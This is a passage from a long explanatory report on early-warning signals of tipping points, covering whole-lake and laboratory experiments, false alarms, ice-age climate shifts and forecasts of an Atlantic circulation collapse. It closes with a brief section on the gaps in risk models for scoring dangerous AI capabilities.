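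Later work has extended these methods. In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier for five kinds of threshold in systems that change in separate steps, such as from one generation to the next. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) predict where the tipping point lies, even from measurements taken at irregular intervals. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) presents TipPFN, a model that can also use records of related systems as examples without retraining. Its developers tested it on more than 20 datasets with several tipping mechanisms and describe its estimates as universal. Although the test was broad, it does not show that the estimates are universal, because the next system may resemble none of the simulations.

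A classifier relies on the assumptions its designers built into the training data, including how common collapse is, instead of the explicit assumptions of the formulas. If half the training series end in collapse but few real lakes are near one, the classifier's estimated probabilities of collapse will tend to be much too high until someone corrects them for the real base rate.

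## Testing slow-recovery signals in lakes and laboratory populations

In an experiment, researchers can push one system toward a threshold on a known schedule and leave a similar one alone. Most historical records lack both the known schedule and the comparison. If the signals appear only in the system that researchers pushed, weather is unlikely to have caused them. Since about 2010, ecologists have run such tests on whole lakes and on small laboratory populations.

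### Adding bass to Peter Lake

The best-known test took place in Peter Lake and Paul Lake, two small lakes in northern Michigan separated by an earthen dike. In 2008 Peter Lake contained mostly small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in the water. Paul Lake had a few hundred adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-year effort to make Peter Lake's food web more like Paul Lake's. The researchers added 12 adult bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009 to the 39 already there. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake had about 1,280 young ones.

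*Passing the point of no return* (Seekell, 2016) explains why this food web can tip. Sunfish compete with young bass, so where sunfish are common, few bass reach adulthood. Once there are enough adult bass to keep sunfish numbers low, more young bass survive, and the growing bass population reduces the sunfish further.

The researchers looked for signals mainly in chlorophyll, a measure of how much algae the water contains. Changes in the fish population affect the algae because fewer small fish means more large zooplankton, which eat algae. Sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes, and staff took a water sample every day. The team used the daily samples to calculate variance, autocorrelation and several other indicators over 28-day windows, and compared the two lakes.

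In the summer of 2009, the variance in Peter Lake rose far above Paul Lake's. Peter Lake's autocorrelation was close to 1 for five weeks from about the end of June. Both signals appeared again in the first half of the summer of 2010. By about August 18, 2010, the two lakes had similar amounts of small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll. The strong signals of June 2009 therefore came more than 13 months before the change was complete.

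### What one lake can prove

The experiment shows that the signals can appear outdoors, in a whole ecosystem, while a change is still under way. Paul Lake had the same weather but no such signals. In each of the three years before the experiment, Peter Lake's chlorophyll had varied less than Paul Lake's, relative to each lake's average, so Peter Lake wasn't naturally more erratic.

But one lake isn't enough to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. A method that worked only half the time would have an even chance of succeeding in a single trial, and one reference lake that gave no warning is weak evidence about how often stable lakes give false alarms. The agreement between indicators is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them came from the same chlorophyll record.

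It is also unclear what caused the signals. Adding predators sets off swings in zooplankton and algae. A slow swing raises the variance, and within a 28-day window it can also push the autocorrelation close to 1, whether or not a threshold is near. Carpenter and colleagues tested for nonlinear behavior and found it in Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not in Paul Lake (p = 0.184). This makes some simple sources of false signals unlikely, but predator–prey cycles are nonlinear too, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know the precise mechanism. The signals may have reflected disruption of the food web rather than slower recovery. A lake manager might find either warning useful, but only slower recovery would support the theory.

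The lead time of more than a year is measured to the end of the change. Seekell, who worked on the experiment, places the tipping point in the third year and the first signals up to a year and a half earlier. A manager would most need to know the last date on which removing bass would still have restored the old food web. Nobody knows that date, because the researchers didn't try to reverse the change.

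### Stopping a bloom in response to a warning

In *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), Michael Pace of the University of Virginia and his team tested whether people can act on such a warning in time. Cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, can form toxic blooms when a lake receives too much phosphorus and nitrogen. The team fertilized Peter Lake and decided in advance how far the indicators had to rise before they would stop fertilizing it.

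According to Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, the team began adding nutrients on June 1, 2015, at 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square meter per day, and stopped on June 29 because the indicators had given a warning. The algae then declined quickly, and Peter Lake soon resembled a lake that had received no nutrients, according to Samarrai (2017), in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*. A third lake, which the team kept fertilizing, had a large bloom. Pace reported that the system had detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom.

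This experiment is the clearest case of anyone acting on a slow-recovery signal. It had a preset trigger and a prepared response, both of which were missing in the years before the collision near Reagan airport. A false alarm would also have done very little harm, since the response was to stop adding fertilizer.

The third lake is only a rough guide to what would have happened in Peter Lake without the response, because lakes that receive the same nutrients can behave differently. The experiment also did not show that the statistics worked better than a simpler rule, such as stopping when chlorophyll reached a certain level. Any rule that stopped the nutrients by late June might have worked as well. Most real lakes receive their nutrients from farms and towns, which nobody can shut off in a day. Pace advised reducing nutrients from the start instead of relying on warnings.

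### How often the lake warnings were right

The same group fertilized lakes in several summers, which gives a rough idea of how reliable the warning signals are. In *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015) compared Peter Lake with Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown. They gave both lakes the same dose of nutrients and counted an indicator as a warning if it rose more than two standard deviations above its level in Paul Lake.

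| | Peter Lake | Tuesday Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | Rose more than 55 days before the bloom | Rose about 14 days after fertilizing began |
| Standard deviation | Rose more than 55 days before the bloom | No rise until day 80 |
| Outcome | Cyanobacterial bloom after 70 days | No cyanobacterial bloom |

The researchers counted this as two correct forecasts, one of a bloom and one of no bloom. The forecast of no bloom was correct only because they required both indicators to rise before predicting a bloom. Autocorrelation alone would have given a false alarm in Tuesday Lake.

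In *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) report on six whole-lake fertilizations, five of which produced a bloom. At least one indicator gave a warning before four of the five, and larger blooms had more warnings. With only five blooms, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Lead times ranged from 1 to 61 days, and one day is enough to warn swimmers but not to prevent a bloom.

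Counting a success when any one indicator rises also makes false alarms more likely. If a team watches six independent indicators, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, at least one will give a false alarm in 47% of stable lakes. Real indicators tend to rise together, so the figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, which combined a new fertilization experiment with earlier ones, including periods without added nutrients. The alarm rate for standard deviation was 2.5 to 8.3 times as high when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. If this ratio held for other lakes and 5% of them were near a bloom, a warning would raise the chance that a given lake was near one from 5% to between 12% and 30%. For autocorrelation, true alarms were no more common than false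 ones in any measured variable.

This fits poorly with the theory, in which slower recovery raises both standard deviation and autocorrelation, and stormy weather can't distort autocorrelation. A rise in standard deviation alone may simply reflect a larger amount of algae, because fluctuations usually grow with the average. If the amount of algae doubles, its standard deviation may double too, without any change in how fast the lake recovers. In that case, the warning could still be useful, but as an early sign of the bloom itself rather than of an approaching threshold.

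Spatial signals have a mixed record too. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017) reported that the spatial pattern of cyanobacteria, mapped with a mobile sensor, changed before an induced bloom. In the later experiment, spatial indicators gave little or no warning. Buelo, Pace and Carpenter found that the indicators varied greatly from one sampling date to the next and were often similar in the fertilized and reference lakes.

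The most recent work, *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms* (Tassone, Foster and colleagues, 2026), used monitoring data from eight American lakes to compare ways of turning an indicator into an alarm. Using a threshold detected more blooms, gave longer warning and produced fewer false alarms than using Kendall's tau.

### Direct tests with cyanobacteria and yeast

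Laboratory populations are less realistic than lakes, but researchers can disturb them and time their recovery, a direct test that is impractical in most natural systems.

In 2012, Annelies Veraart and colleagues tested for slow recovery in cyanobacteria that strong light can damage. A dense population survives because the cells shade each other. Above a critical light level, the shade is no longer enough, more cells die, and the remaining ones are even more exposed. The researchers raised the light in steps, periodically removed a small part of the population and measured how fast it grew back. Recovery slowed over a wide range of light levels leading up to the threshold, and autocorrelation rose. They concluded that the signals can't predict when a population will collapse, because chance events also affect the timing, but may help rank systems from resilient to fragile.

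Lei Dai and colleagues published a similar test on yeast in the same year. Yeast cells break down sugar outside their walls, which also feeds their neighbors, so a population that becomes too sparse can't feed itself. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh food. The smaller the fraction, the closer the population was to collapse. Near the threshold, fluctuations in population size became larger and lasted longer, and populations were less able to survive a disturbance.

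Dai's team kept different populations at different fixed distances from the threshold. This avoids a problem with most real warnings, where the system keeps moving while analysts collect enough data to measure its recovery.

Together, these two experiments are strong evidence that critical slowing down happens in living things. They are much weaker evidence that it can provide warnings in nature, because the researchers chose systems with a well-understood threshold and measured them under nearly constant conditions.

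### Water fleas

John Drake and Blaine Griffen had already tested the indirect signals in 2010, using laboratory populations of *Daphnia magna*, a water flea. They gradually cut the food for some groups until the populations could no longer sustain themselves, and kept conditions constant for others. Four indicators signaled the approaching threshold up to 110 days, or about eight generations, in advance. The indicators didn't change in the same way in the populations with constant conditions.

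The comparison populations were essential because the water fleas' numbers had been changing even before the food supply began to fall. Without a stable population to compare against, it was harder to separate these changes from the signal. A conservation officer monitoring a single declining population would have the same problem.

Warning signals performed much worse in a later experiment on the same species. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* analyzed eight populations exposed to a gut parasite. Four stayed at 10°C, too cold for the parasite to spread. The other four warmed by half a degree every 15 days and reached the epidemic threshold of 12°C on day 60. Before that day, variance rose significantly in two of the four warmed populations, but also in one of the four that stayed cold.

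Eight populations are too few for a firm conclusion, and the sampling was poor. The researchers tested 12 animals from each population every third day, and before the threshold they never found more than five infected. With counts that low, a change from no infected animals to one can look like a trend.

Sampling explains only part of the result. The researchers also simulated 1,000 warming and 1,000 constant populations and used the full infection counts. Even with these complete data, the indicator did little better than chance. With 15-day windows, a randomly chosen warming population had a stronger rise in variance than a randomly chosen constant one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. One likely reason is that the whole approach to the threshold took only 60 days, little more than half of the longest warning that Drake and Griffen found.

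Another study of warming gave a more favorable result. Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, built a model from measured growth rates and found that its recovery slowed near a temperature threshold they had tested in experiments. This supports the theory for that threshold but doesn't show that anyone could detect the signal in real population counts.

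### Watching behavior as well as numbers

Animals under stress may move differently or stop growing before their numbers fall. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, reduced a microscopic predator's food supply in several ways and tracked its body size and abundance. Adding body size to the usual indicators improved predictions of collapse.

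Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, studied population collapse in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that reproduces about once a day. They kept 30 populations in small dishes, and a camera on a robotic arm filmed each dish every three hours. Ten populations received a growing daily dose of copper, ten received five predatory flatworms all at once, and ten were left alone. The researchers defined collapse as a fall in abundance to below 10% of its earlier level.

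With copper, the changes came in this order:

| Change compared with the undisturbed populations | Generations before collapse |
|---|---|
| Slower swimming | 2.1 |
| Shorter bodies | 1.3 |
| More variable abundance | 1.1 |
| Lower abundance | 0.5 |

Swimming speed therefore gave about twice as much warning as the statistical signal. But copper interferes with feeding, so slower swimming may be a symptom of this particular poison. A sudden threat also leaves little time for any signal to develop. With flatworms, the numbers fell right away, and neither swimming speed nor body length changed clearly beforehand.

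The researchers excluded three populations from the analysis: an undisturbed one that collapsed for unknown reasons and two that survived the flatworms. This makes sense for a study of what happens before a collapse, but those three would be among the most interesting cases for judging how reliable a warning is, because they didn't do what the experimenters expected.

### Flickering in a Chinese lake

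Lake sediment can extend the record to before monitoring began. In 2012, Rong Wang and colleagues studied mud from Lake Erhai in southwestern China. The lake became rich in nutrients and algae around 2001. Diatoms, a kind of algae with glassy shells, sink to the bottom and are preserved, so each layer of mud shows which species were common when it formed.

The variance of this record began to rise 10 to 30 years before the change, while autocorrelation fell. Slower recovery would have raised autocorrelation, so Wang's team concluded that the lake had been flickering between its two states. A mathematical model of the lake produced the same pattern.

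This finding is useful because it suggests even sparse data can contain a warning. But if rising autocorrelation counts as a warning (slowing down) and falling autocorrelation does too (flickering), almost any record with rising variance can count as a warning in hindsight. A forecaster would have to decide beforehand which pattern to expect, for example based on the usual size of the disturbances.

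The sediment may also have produced part of the pattern. Pressure compacts the deeper mud, so an older slice can cover more years than a recent one of the same thickness. Averaging over more years smooths out fluctuations and lowers the variance. If analysts interpolate between slices, the older values become artificially similar, which raises their autocorrelation. Both effects weaken toward the present, so variance could rise and autocorrelation fall even if the lake never flickered. Lake Erhai had no reference lake to help separate these explanations.

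### What the successes have in common

In the successful experiments, the researchers knew what was pushing the system, measured it often, had a stable system or period for comparison, and expected a transition. Lake Erhai is a partial exception, because the researchers had sparse data and studied a change that had already happened. Routine lake records usually lack several of these conditions, and O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* that most indicators did no better than chance in such records.

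Knowing what drives a change helps researchers choose what to measure. The Peter Lake team knew from a food-web model and earlier experiments that changes among the fish would affect the algae.

In 2011 Carpenter warned that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*. Automated sensors have since become more common, making frequent measurement easier. Batt and colleagues found that autocorrelation in the fertilized lake behaved similarly at different time scales, so managers may not need to choose the sampling interval very precisely.

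Reference systems are harder to find, because no other ocean can serve as a reference for the Atlantic and climate change affects neighboring lakes together. Seekell proposes conditional heteroskedasticity, an indicator that needs no reference system. It detects whether variability comes in bursts and has a built-in statistical threshold for issuing a warning. In the bass experiment, it was the most powerful of the indicators that Seekell and colleagues tested and the best at avoiding false alarms, but the experiment covered only one pair of lakes.

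Early-warning signals can still fail under these conditions. The parasite experiment had a known driver, undisturbed populations and an expected transition, but its signals performed poorly even in simulations with complete data.

The experiments also make the method look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers were trying to cause blooms. Five of the six lake fertilizations ended in one. At that base rate, a method with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would give true warnings about 95% of the time, compared with 17% in the earlier example of 1,000 lakes.

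## Transitions without warning and warnings without transitions

Critical slowing down comes before a transition if a driver moves the system slowly toward a threshold and random disturbances stay small. Systems can also tip in other ways, some of which give no warning. Fluctuations can grow or last longer even when no threshold is nearby.

### How a system can tip unannounced

A single large shock can cause a transition without warning. A hard enough push sends the ball over the hill even if the valley is deep and the ball has always rolled back quickly. In the same way, a storm that uproots most of a lake's plants might turn the water turbid.

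A driver can also change too fast for the system to follow. Suppose the whole valley slides sideways at speed $c$ but keeps its shape. The earlier equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r - (x - ct)^2$$

If $y = x - ct$ is the ball's position relative to the moving valley, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (r - c) - y^2$$

This is the original equation with $r - c$ in place of $r$. A faster valley leaves the ball further behind, and once $c$ exceeds $r$, the hill catches up with the ball and passes it. With $r = 0.25$, the ball stays in the valley at a speed of 0.2 but not at 0.3, although the valley is equally deep in both cases. Researchers call this *rate-induced tipping*. If the speed increases slowly, the recovery rate, $2\sqrt{r-c}$, falls too. But if the speed jumps from 0.1 to 0.3, there is no earlier slowing to detect.

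Fast change can also delay the warning until after a system has crossed an ordinary threshold. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulated 10,000 systems that a driver pushed quickly across a threshold. Variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after the systems had crossed it. The rise was smaller when Lohmann estimated it from single records with a sliding window, as analysts of real data must.

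Chaotic systems have no single valley bottom to return to, because their state keeps changing irregularly even without outside disturbances. Hastings and Wysham (2010) argued that many ecological systems cannot be described by a smooth valley and will not show the usual signals before they shift. They illustrated this with several model ecosystems under slowly changing conditions. Lohmann still expects recovery to slow in chaotic systems, but doubts that ordinary variance and autocorrelation will always reveal it. Two nearly identical simulations can show the same signals even though only one tips.

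Sometimes recovery does slow, but not in the variable people measure, as in Lohmann's earlier model of the Atlantic currents. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that even fairly simple ecological models can collapse without showing the most common signals. They add that researchers often learn only after the collapse which variable mattered. Infrequent sampling can also hide a signal, because disturbances die away between measurements.

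### Abrupt warmings in the last ice age

During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed within decades and then slowly cooled. Scientists call these warmings Dansgaard–Oeschger events and disagree about whether they had warning signs. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, examined a detailed ice core record and found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of the events. They also cited evidence that the waiting times between events look random, as if the chance of an event did not depend on the time since the last one. They concluded that short-term fluctuations had caused the events, and that predicting such events might be "wishful thinking".

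Ditlevsen and Johnsen also criticized the earlier finding by Dakos and co-authors that autocorrelation rose before eight ancient climate changes. Slower recovery should raise variance as well as autocorrelation, unless the noise weakens by the same proportion at the same time. Ditlevsen and Johnsen considered this too much of a coincidence and argued that a rise in only one indicator is not a valid warning. This rule is strict, because the noise in a real climate can change. But anyone who relies on autocorrelation alone should have independent evidence that the noise weakened.

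The lack of a significant signal does not prove that chance caused the events. In Ditlevsen and Johnsen's simulations, rising autocorrelation was hard to detect even when the system was approaching a threshold. The climate scientist Niklas Boers argued in 2018 that warnings do appear in the faster fluctuations of a higher-resolution version of the ice core record. Those fluctuations are a reasonable place to look, but an analyst is more likely to find a signal by chance when trying several frequency ranges after the standard indicators have failed.

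### How a signal can appear when nothing tips

Noise can produce a false signal if it becomes more persistent. The formula for autocorrelation assumes that each random push is unrelated to the last, but weather comes in spells. If the spells get longer, successive measurements become more alike even though the system recovers as fast as before.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, simulated 10,000 records of a system with no tipping point but with a trend and increasingly persistent noise. They applied three methods for estimating when a system will tip. Extrapolating the autocorrelation gave a date for about three-quarters of the records, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method gave one for all of them. The third method, which allows for persistent noise, gave a date for about half, because it extrapolates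 any trend, however small, and a chance trend is equally likely to go up or down.

Changes in measurement can have similar effects. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) shows that interpolating between sparse early measurements smooths the early part of a record, so the variance rises as the data become more frequent. Averaging a growing number of records can raise the autocorrelation instead. In both examples the other indicator fell, so requiring both indicators to rise would have prevented a false alarm. But the way some natural records form can make both rise. Melt layers in an ice core form only above the melting point, so a warming climate can turn a nearly flat record into one with large, persistent fluctuations.

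A single event can also mislead. Rietkerk and colleagues analyzed a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which included the huge eruption of the Samalas volcano in 1257. Variance rose significantly across 24% of the Earth's surface and autocorrelation across 20%. Neither share was significant overall, though both far exceed the 5% expected from chance at that significance level. Neighboring places have similar weather, so false signals appear in clusters, and only a share above about 30% would have been significant for that period.

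False signals are hardest to rule out when a gradual change really does slow recovery. Rietkerk and colleagues ran a simple model of the Atlantic currents with a strong feedback, which made the currents tip, and with a weak one, which made them decline smoothly and reversibly. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both cases. The formulas for these indicators include the recovery rate, the noise and the sampling interval, but not whether the system has a tipping point. A system whose recovery slows and then speeds up again therefore looks the same at first as one approaching a tipping point. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no critical transitions.

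A statistically significant trend can be evidence against a tipping point. Rietkerk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which Kendall's tau is 0.3, which is significant compared with a stable system. But in their model, a tau of 0.3 was about five times as likely before a smooth transition as before a tipping point. If experts had considered a smooth transition twice as likely as a tipping point beforehand, the chance of a tipping point would fall from 33% to about 9%.

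### Testing only the systems that collapsed

Boettiger and Hastings compare testing a method only on known collapses to a mistake in a California trial. A mathematics instructor testified that the chance of a random person matching the culprit's description was less than 1 in 12 million. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 1968. Several people in a city of millions might match the description, so the number was not the chance that the man was innocent.

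Chance collapses raise a similar problem. Any one stable system is unlikely to collapse by chance, but someone who searches a long history for sudden collapses may find many that happened this way. To see whether such cases would show false warnings, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that grows back after small losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept all conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point. In 266 of 1,000 runs it collapsed anyway, because of an unlucky series of births and deaths. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number of runs as 20,000.)

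They then analyzed the 500 measurements before each collapse in the usual way, with a sliding window and Kendall's tau. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more in these runs than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance has to fall quickly, because otherwise it would probably recover. The last measurements before the threshold are therefore unusually low and close to each other. The low values raise the variance, and their similarity raises the autocorrelation.

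At the time of these warnings, each population was still much more likely to recover than to collapse. Most other populations with the same decline would have recovered, and a collection of famous collapses would not include them. The warnings therefore can't be counted as successes just because every population in the collection did collapse.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an explicit model of a system approaching a threshold. It gave no false signal in any of the 266 runs, but they do not consider the method immune to the bias. They prefer an experiment with several copies of the same system, in which researchers also count the copies that do not collapse.

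### How the signals perform in lake monitoring data

Routine monitoring data are a harder test of early-warning indicators than the Peter Lake experiments, because nobody designed the monitoring to detect slower recovery. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) chose five well-studied lakes that had changed abruptly and calculated four indicators for 16 series of measurements from before the changes.

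| Indicator | Series in which it changed as expected |
|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | 10 of 16 |
| Share of slow fluctuations | 10 of 16 |
| Standard deviation | 9 of 16 |
| Skewness (how lopsided the data are) | 7 of 16 |

At least one indicator gave a warning in 14 of the 16 series, but if each indicator had moved up or down at random, at least one would have given a warning in about 15. In theory, autocorrelation and standard deviation should usually rise together, but they did so in only five series, about as many as if they had been unrelated. Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes without a transition, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate in real lakes.

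O'Brien and colleagues did include stable cases. They examined plant-like and animal plankton separately in nine lakes and judged that only 4 of the 18 groups had gone through a critical transition. They then tested whether the indicators could distinguish 44 series that led up to such a transition from 242 that did not. This table shows two of the methods: EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated collapses, and a method that combines many plankton series into one indicator.

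| Method | Data | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled version | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, unscaled version | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled version | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, scaled version | Yearly | 8% | 3% |
| Combined indicator | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Combined indicator | Yearly | 70% | 48% |

The unscaled version of EWSNet detected nearly every transition because it gave a warning for nearly every lake. The combined indicator performed best overall, but if 5% of lakes were near a transition, a lake with a warning based on yearly data would still have only about a 7% chance of being near one. These results are also somewhat optimistic, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the data processing that worked best for the lakes with transitions.

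Part of the problem may be how analysts turn an indicator into a warning. On yearly data, single-series indicators were right 67% of the time when analysts required them to cross a threshold, but only 29% of the time when analysts looked for a rising trend. The uncertainty is large, but these results agree with those of Tassone and colleagues.

### The forecast of an Atlantic collapse

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the north, the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt helps the water sink, so if the flow weakens and brings less salt, the northern water becomes lighter and the flow weakens further. Extra fresh water from rain or melting ice could start this process.

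Peter Ditlevsen, who had co-written the skeptical paper on ice-age warmings, published the best-known forecast of an AMOC collapse with Susanne Ditlevsen in 2023. They used sea surface temperatures in the North Atlantic as a stand-in for the AMOC's strength and fitted a model of a system approaching a threshold. They estimated that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. The interval is valid only if the model is right and the AMOC is in fact approaching a threshold.

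Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to other data. The method predicted a collapse this century with the temperature dataset the Ditlevsens used, but after the year 3000 with another dataset. When they also varied which parts of the ocean represented the AMOC, some of the predicted dates were after 4700. A third dataset comes in 200 versions that reflect its uncertainties, and in some tests the method predicted no collapse for almost a quarter of them.

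The dataset matters because the method relies on variance, and ships took few measurements in the early decades. The procedure that filled the gaps in the Ditlevsens' dataset dampened the early fluctuations, so at least part of the later rise in variance is artificial.

The model is also doubtful. It implies that disturbances to the AMOC fade in about four months, whereas the AMOC's largest fluctuations in climate models last between 5 and 100 years. The method could mistake one of these slow fluctuations for an approach to the threshold. It also assumes that the pressure on the AMOC will keep growing at a constant rate. If that pressure follows the warming effect of carbon dioxide, constant growth would require an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use.

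These objections are strong enough to set the date aside. They do not show that the circulation is safe.

### Indicators based on ocean physics

Some oceanographers look for signs of the salt feedback. If the AMOC carries fresh water out of the Atlantic, weakening it leaves more fresh water behind, which weakens it further. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, slowly added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a complex climate model until the AMOC collapsed. The most useful sign was the amount of fresh water the AMOC carried across the Atlantic's southern boundary, which reached a minimum before the collapse. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) puts that minimum about 25 years before the collapse. Standard statistical signals were less dependable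 because they changed with the period analyzed.

Datasets that combine observations with models suggest that the real AMOC is moving toward this minimum. The indicator has a clearer link to a collapse than rising variance does, but nobody has observed an AMOC collapse to test it on. Rietkerk and colleagues point out that researchers also need to know how often the same signal would appear under similar conditions without a collapse.

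An abrupt shift in the Gulf Stream's path may be another sign of an approaching AMOC collapse. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated an AMOC collapse in a detailed ocean model. As the AMOC weakened, the Gulf Stream drifted north off the coast of North Carolina. It then jumped 219 km within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites show a significant northward drift since 1993, which supports the view that the AMOC is already weakening, but in the simulation only the jump was a sign that collapse was approaching.

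Climate models give different results on whether the AMOC is likely to collapse. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models with extreme greenhouse gas levels or large amounts of fresh water. The AMOC weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Lohmann cites other simulations in which the AMOC collapses within two centuries as carbon dioxide rises, but it is unclear whether these are lasting changes of state. The AMOC may also have intermediate states, since Lohmann showed in 2025 that water could stop sinking in one region before another.

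The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, found no abrupt collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) before 2100 in the latest generation of models it reviewed. But *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026) notes that the IPCC no longer has high confidence in this result. Many researchers worry that the AMOC is too stable in these models.

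The speed of warming could matter as well as the amount. Lohmann reports that the AMOC has shown rate-induced tipping in several ocean and climate models. *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (2026) cites a study by van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra on how the AMOC can fail to keep up with a stable state when the climate changes rapidly. Standard warning signals, such as rising variance, could mislead in such cases. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) found that variance in a simple AMOC model with a rapidly changing driver rose both in runs that tipped and in runs that did not.

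### Lost resilience without a date

Many defenders of early-warning signals agree that the signals cannot date a collapse. Boers, who reported signs of declining AMOC stability in 2021, co-authored Ben-Yami's critique, which argues that detecting slower recovery requires fewer assumptions than predicting when a system will tip. When Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for the uncertainties in the ocean data, the AMOC's recovery still appeared to have slowed significantly, but the estimated collapse dates ranged from 2050 to never.

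Scheffer and colleagues made a similarly modest claim in 2009. Discover quotes them as writing that signals could help in "judging whether the probability of an event is increasing" if people already had reason to suspect a transition. This fairly describes what slower recovery can show. Even so, the evidence for the AMOC is unsettled. Lohmann notes that variability has risen in some parts of the ocean and fallen in others nearby, so the result depends on where researchers look.

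Lohmann recommends that researchers first use realistic models to find out which variable slows down before a collapse, then check that it fits the feedback thought to cause the collapse, and only then look for slower recovery in observations. Gsell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for lakes. Choosing the variable this way makes false alarms less likely, but it removes much of the original appeal of early-warning signals, which was that they would work without a detailed model of the system.

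Even with the right variable, the records may be too short. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found signals up to 250 years before the AMOC collapsed in a complex climate model, but detecting them took about 550 years of monitoring. Direct, continuous measurements of the AMOC began in 2004.

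## Scoring precursors of dangerous AI capabilities without a validated risk model

To score a new AI capability the way the NRC scores a broken diesel generator, an analyst needs a risk model of the steps from the capability to a severe harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Researchers have begun to build such models, mainly for cyberattacks, but they have no catastrophes to check the results against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the field as being at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries.

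### What a nuclear risk model supplies

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, used a workshop with 22 experts to list what AI risk models still lack. This table compares their findings with what the NRC has:

| What the NRC's model supplies | What exists for AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A defined end state, core damage | Some legal definitions of catastrophe, but company thresholds that mostly describe capabilities |
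| A list of accident sequences | A shared catalogue of attack steps for cyberattacks, with no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control |
| Failure rates, with counts of failures and demands | Test scores for AI models, but few counts of attempted attacks |
| Estimates of shared causes | Usually an assumption that the steps are independent |
| Checks against real events | No catastrophes, and poor records of near misses |

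The lack of a definite end state is the easiest gap to close. California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which is about as definite as core damage. Company policies tend to use vaguer phrases, such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model gives someone making a biological weapon. Two assessors could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it provides meaningful uplift.

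For cyberattacks, analysts can take their sequences from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. Even for cyberattacks, a set of models covers only some of the ways to cause harm, so the total is best read as a lower bound.

The missing counts of attempts are a harder problem. The NRC can count a diesel generator's tests as well as its failures, but many attempted cyberattacks are never reported. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers publish very little, and usually only about attacks that worked. Victims often keep quiet too, and can't report attacks they never noticed. Ten known successes for one kind of attack could have come from 20 attempts or 10,000.

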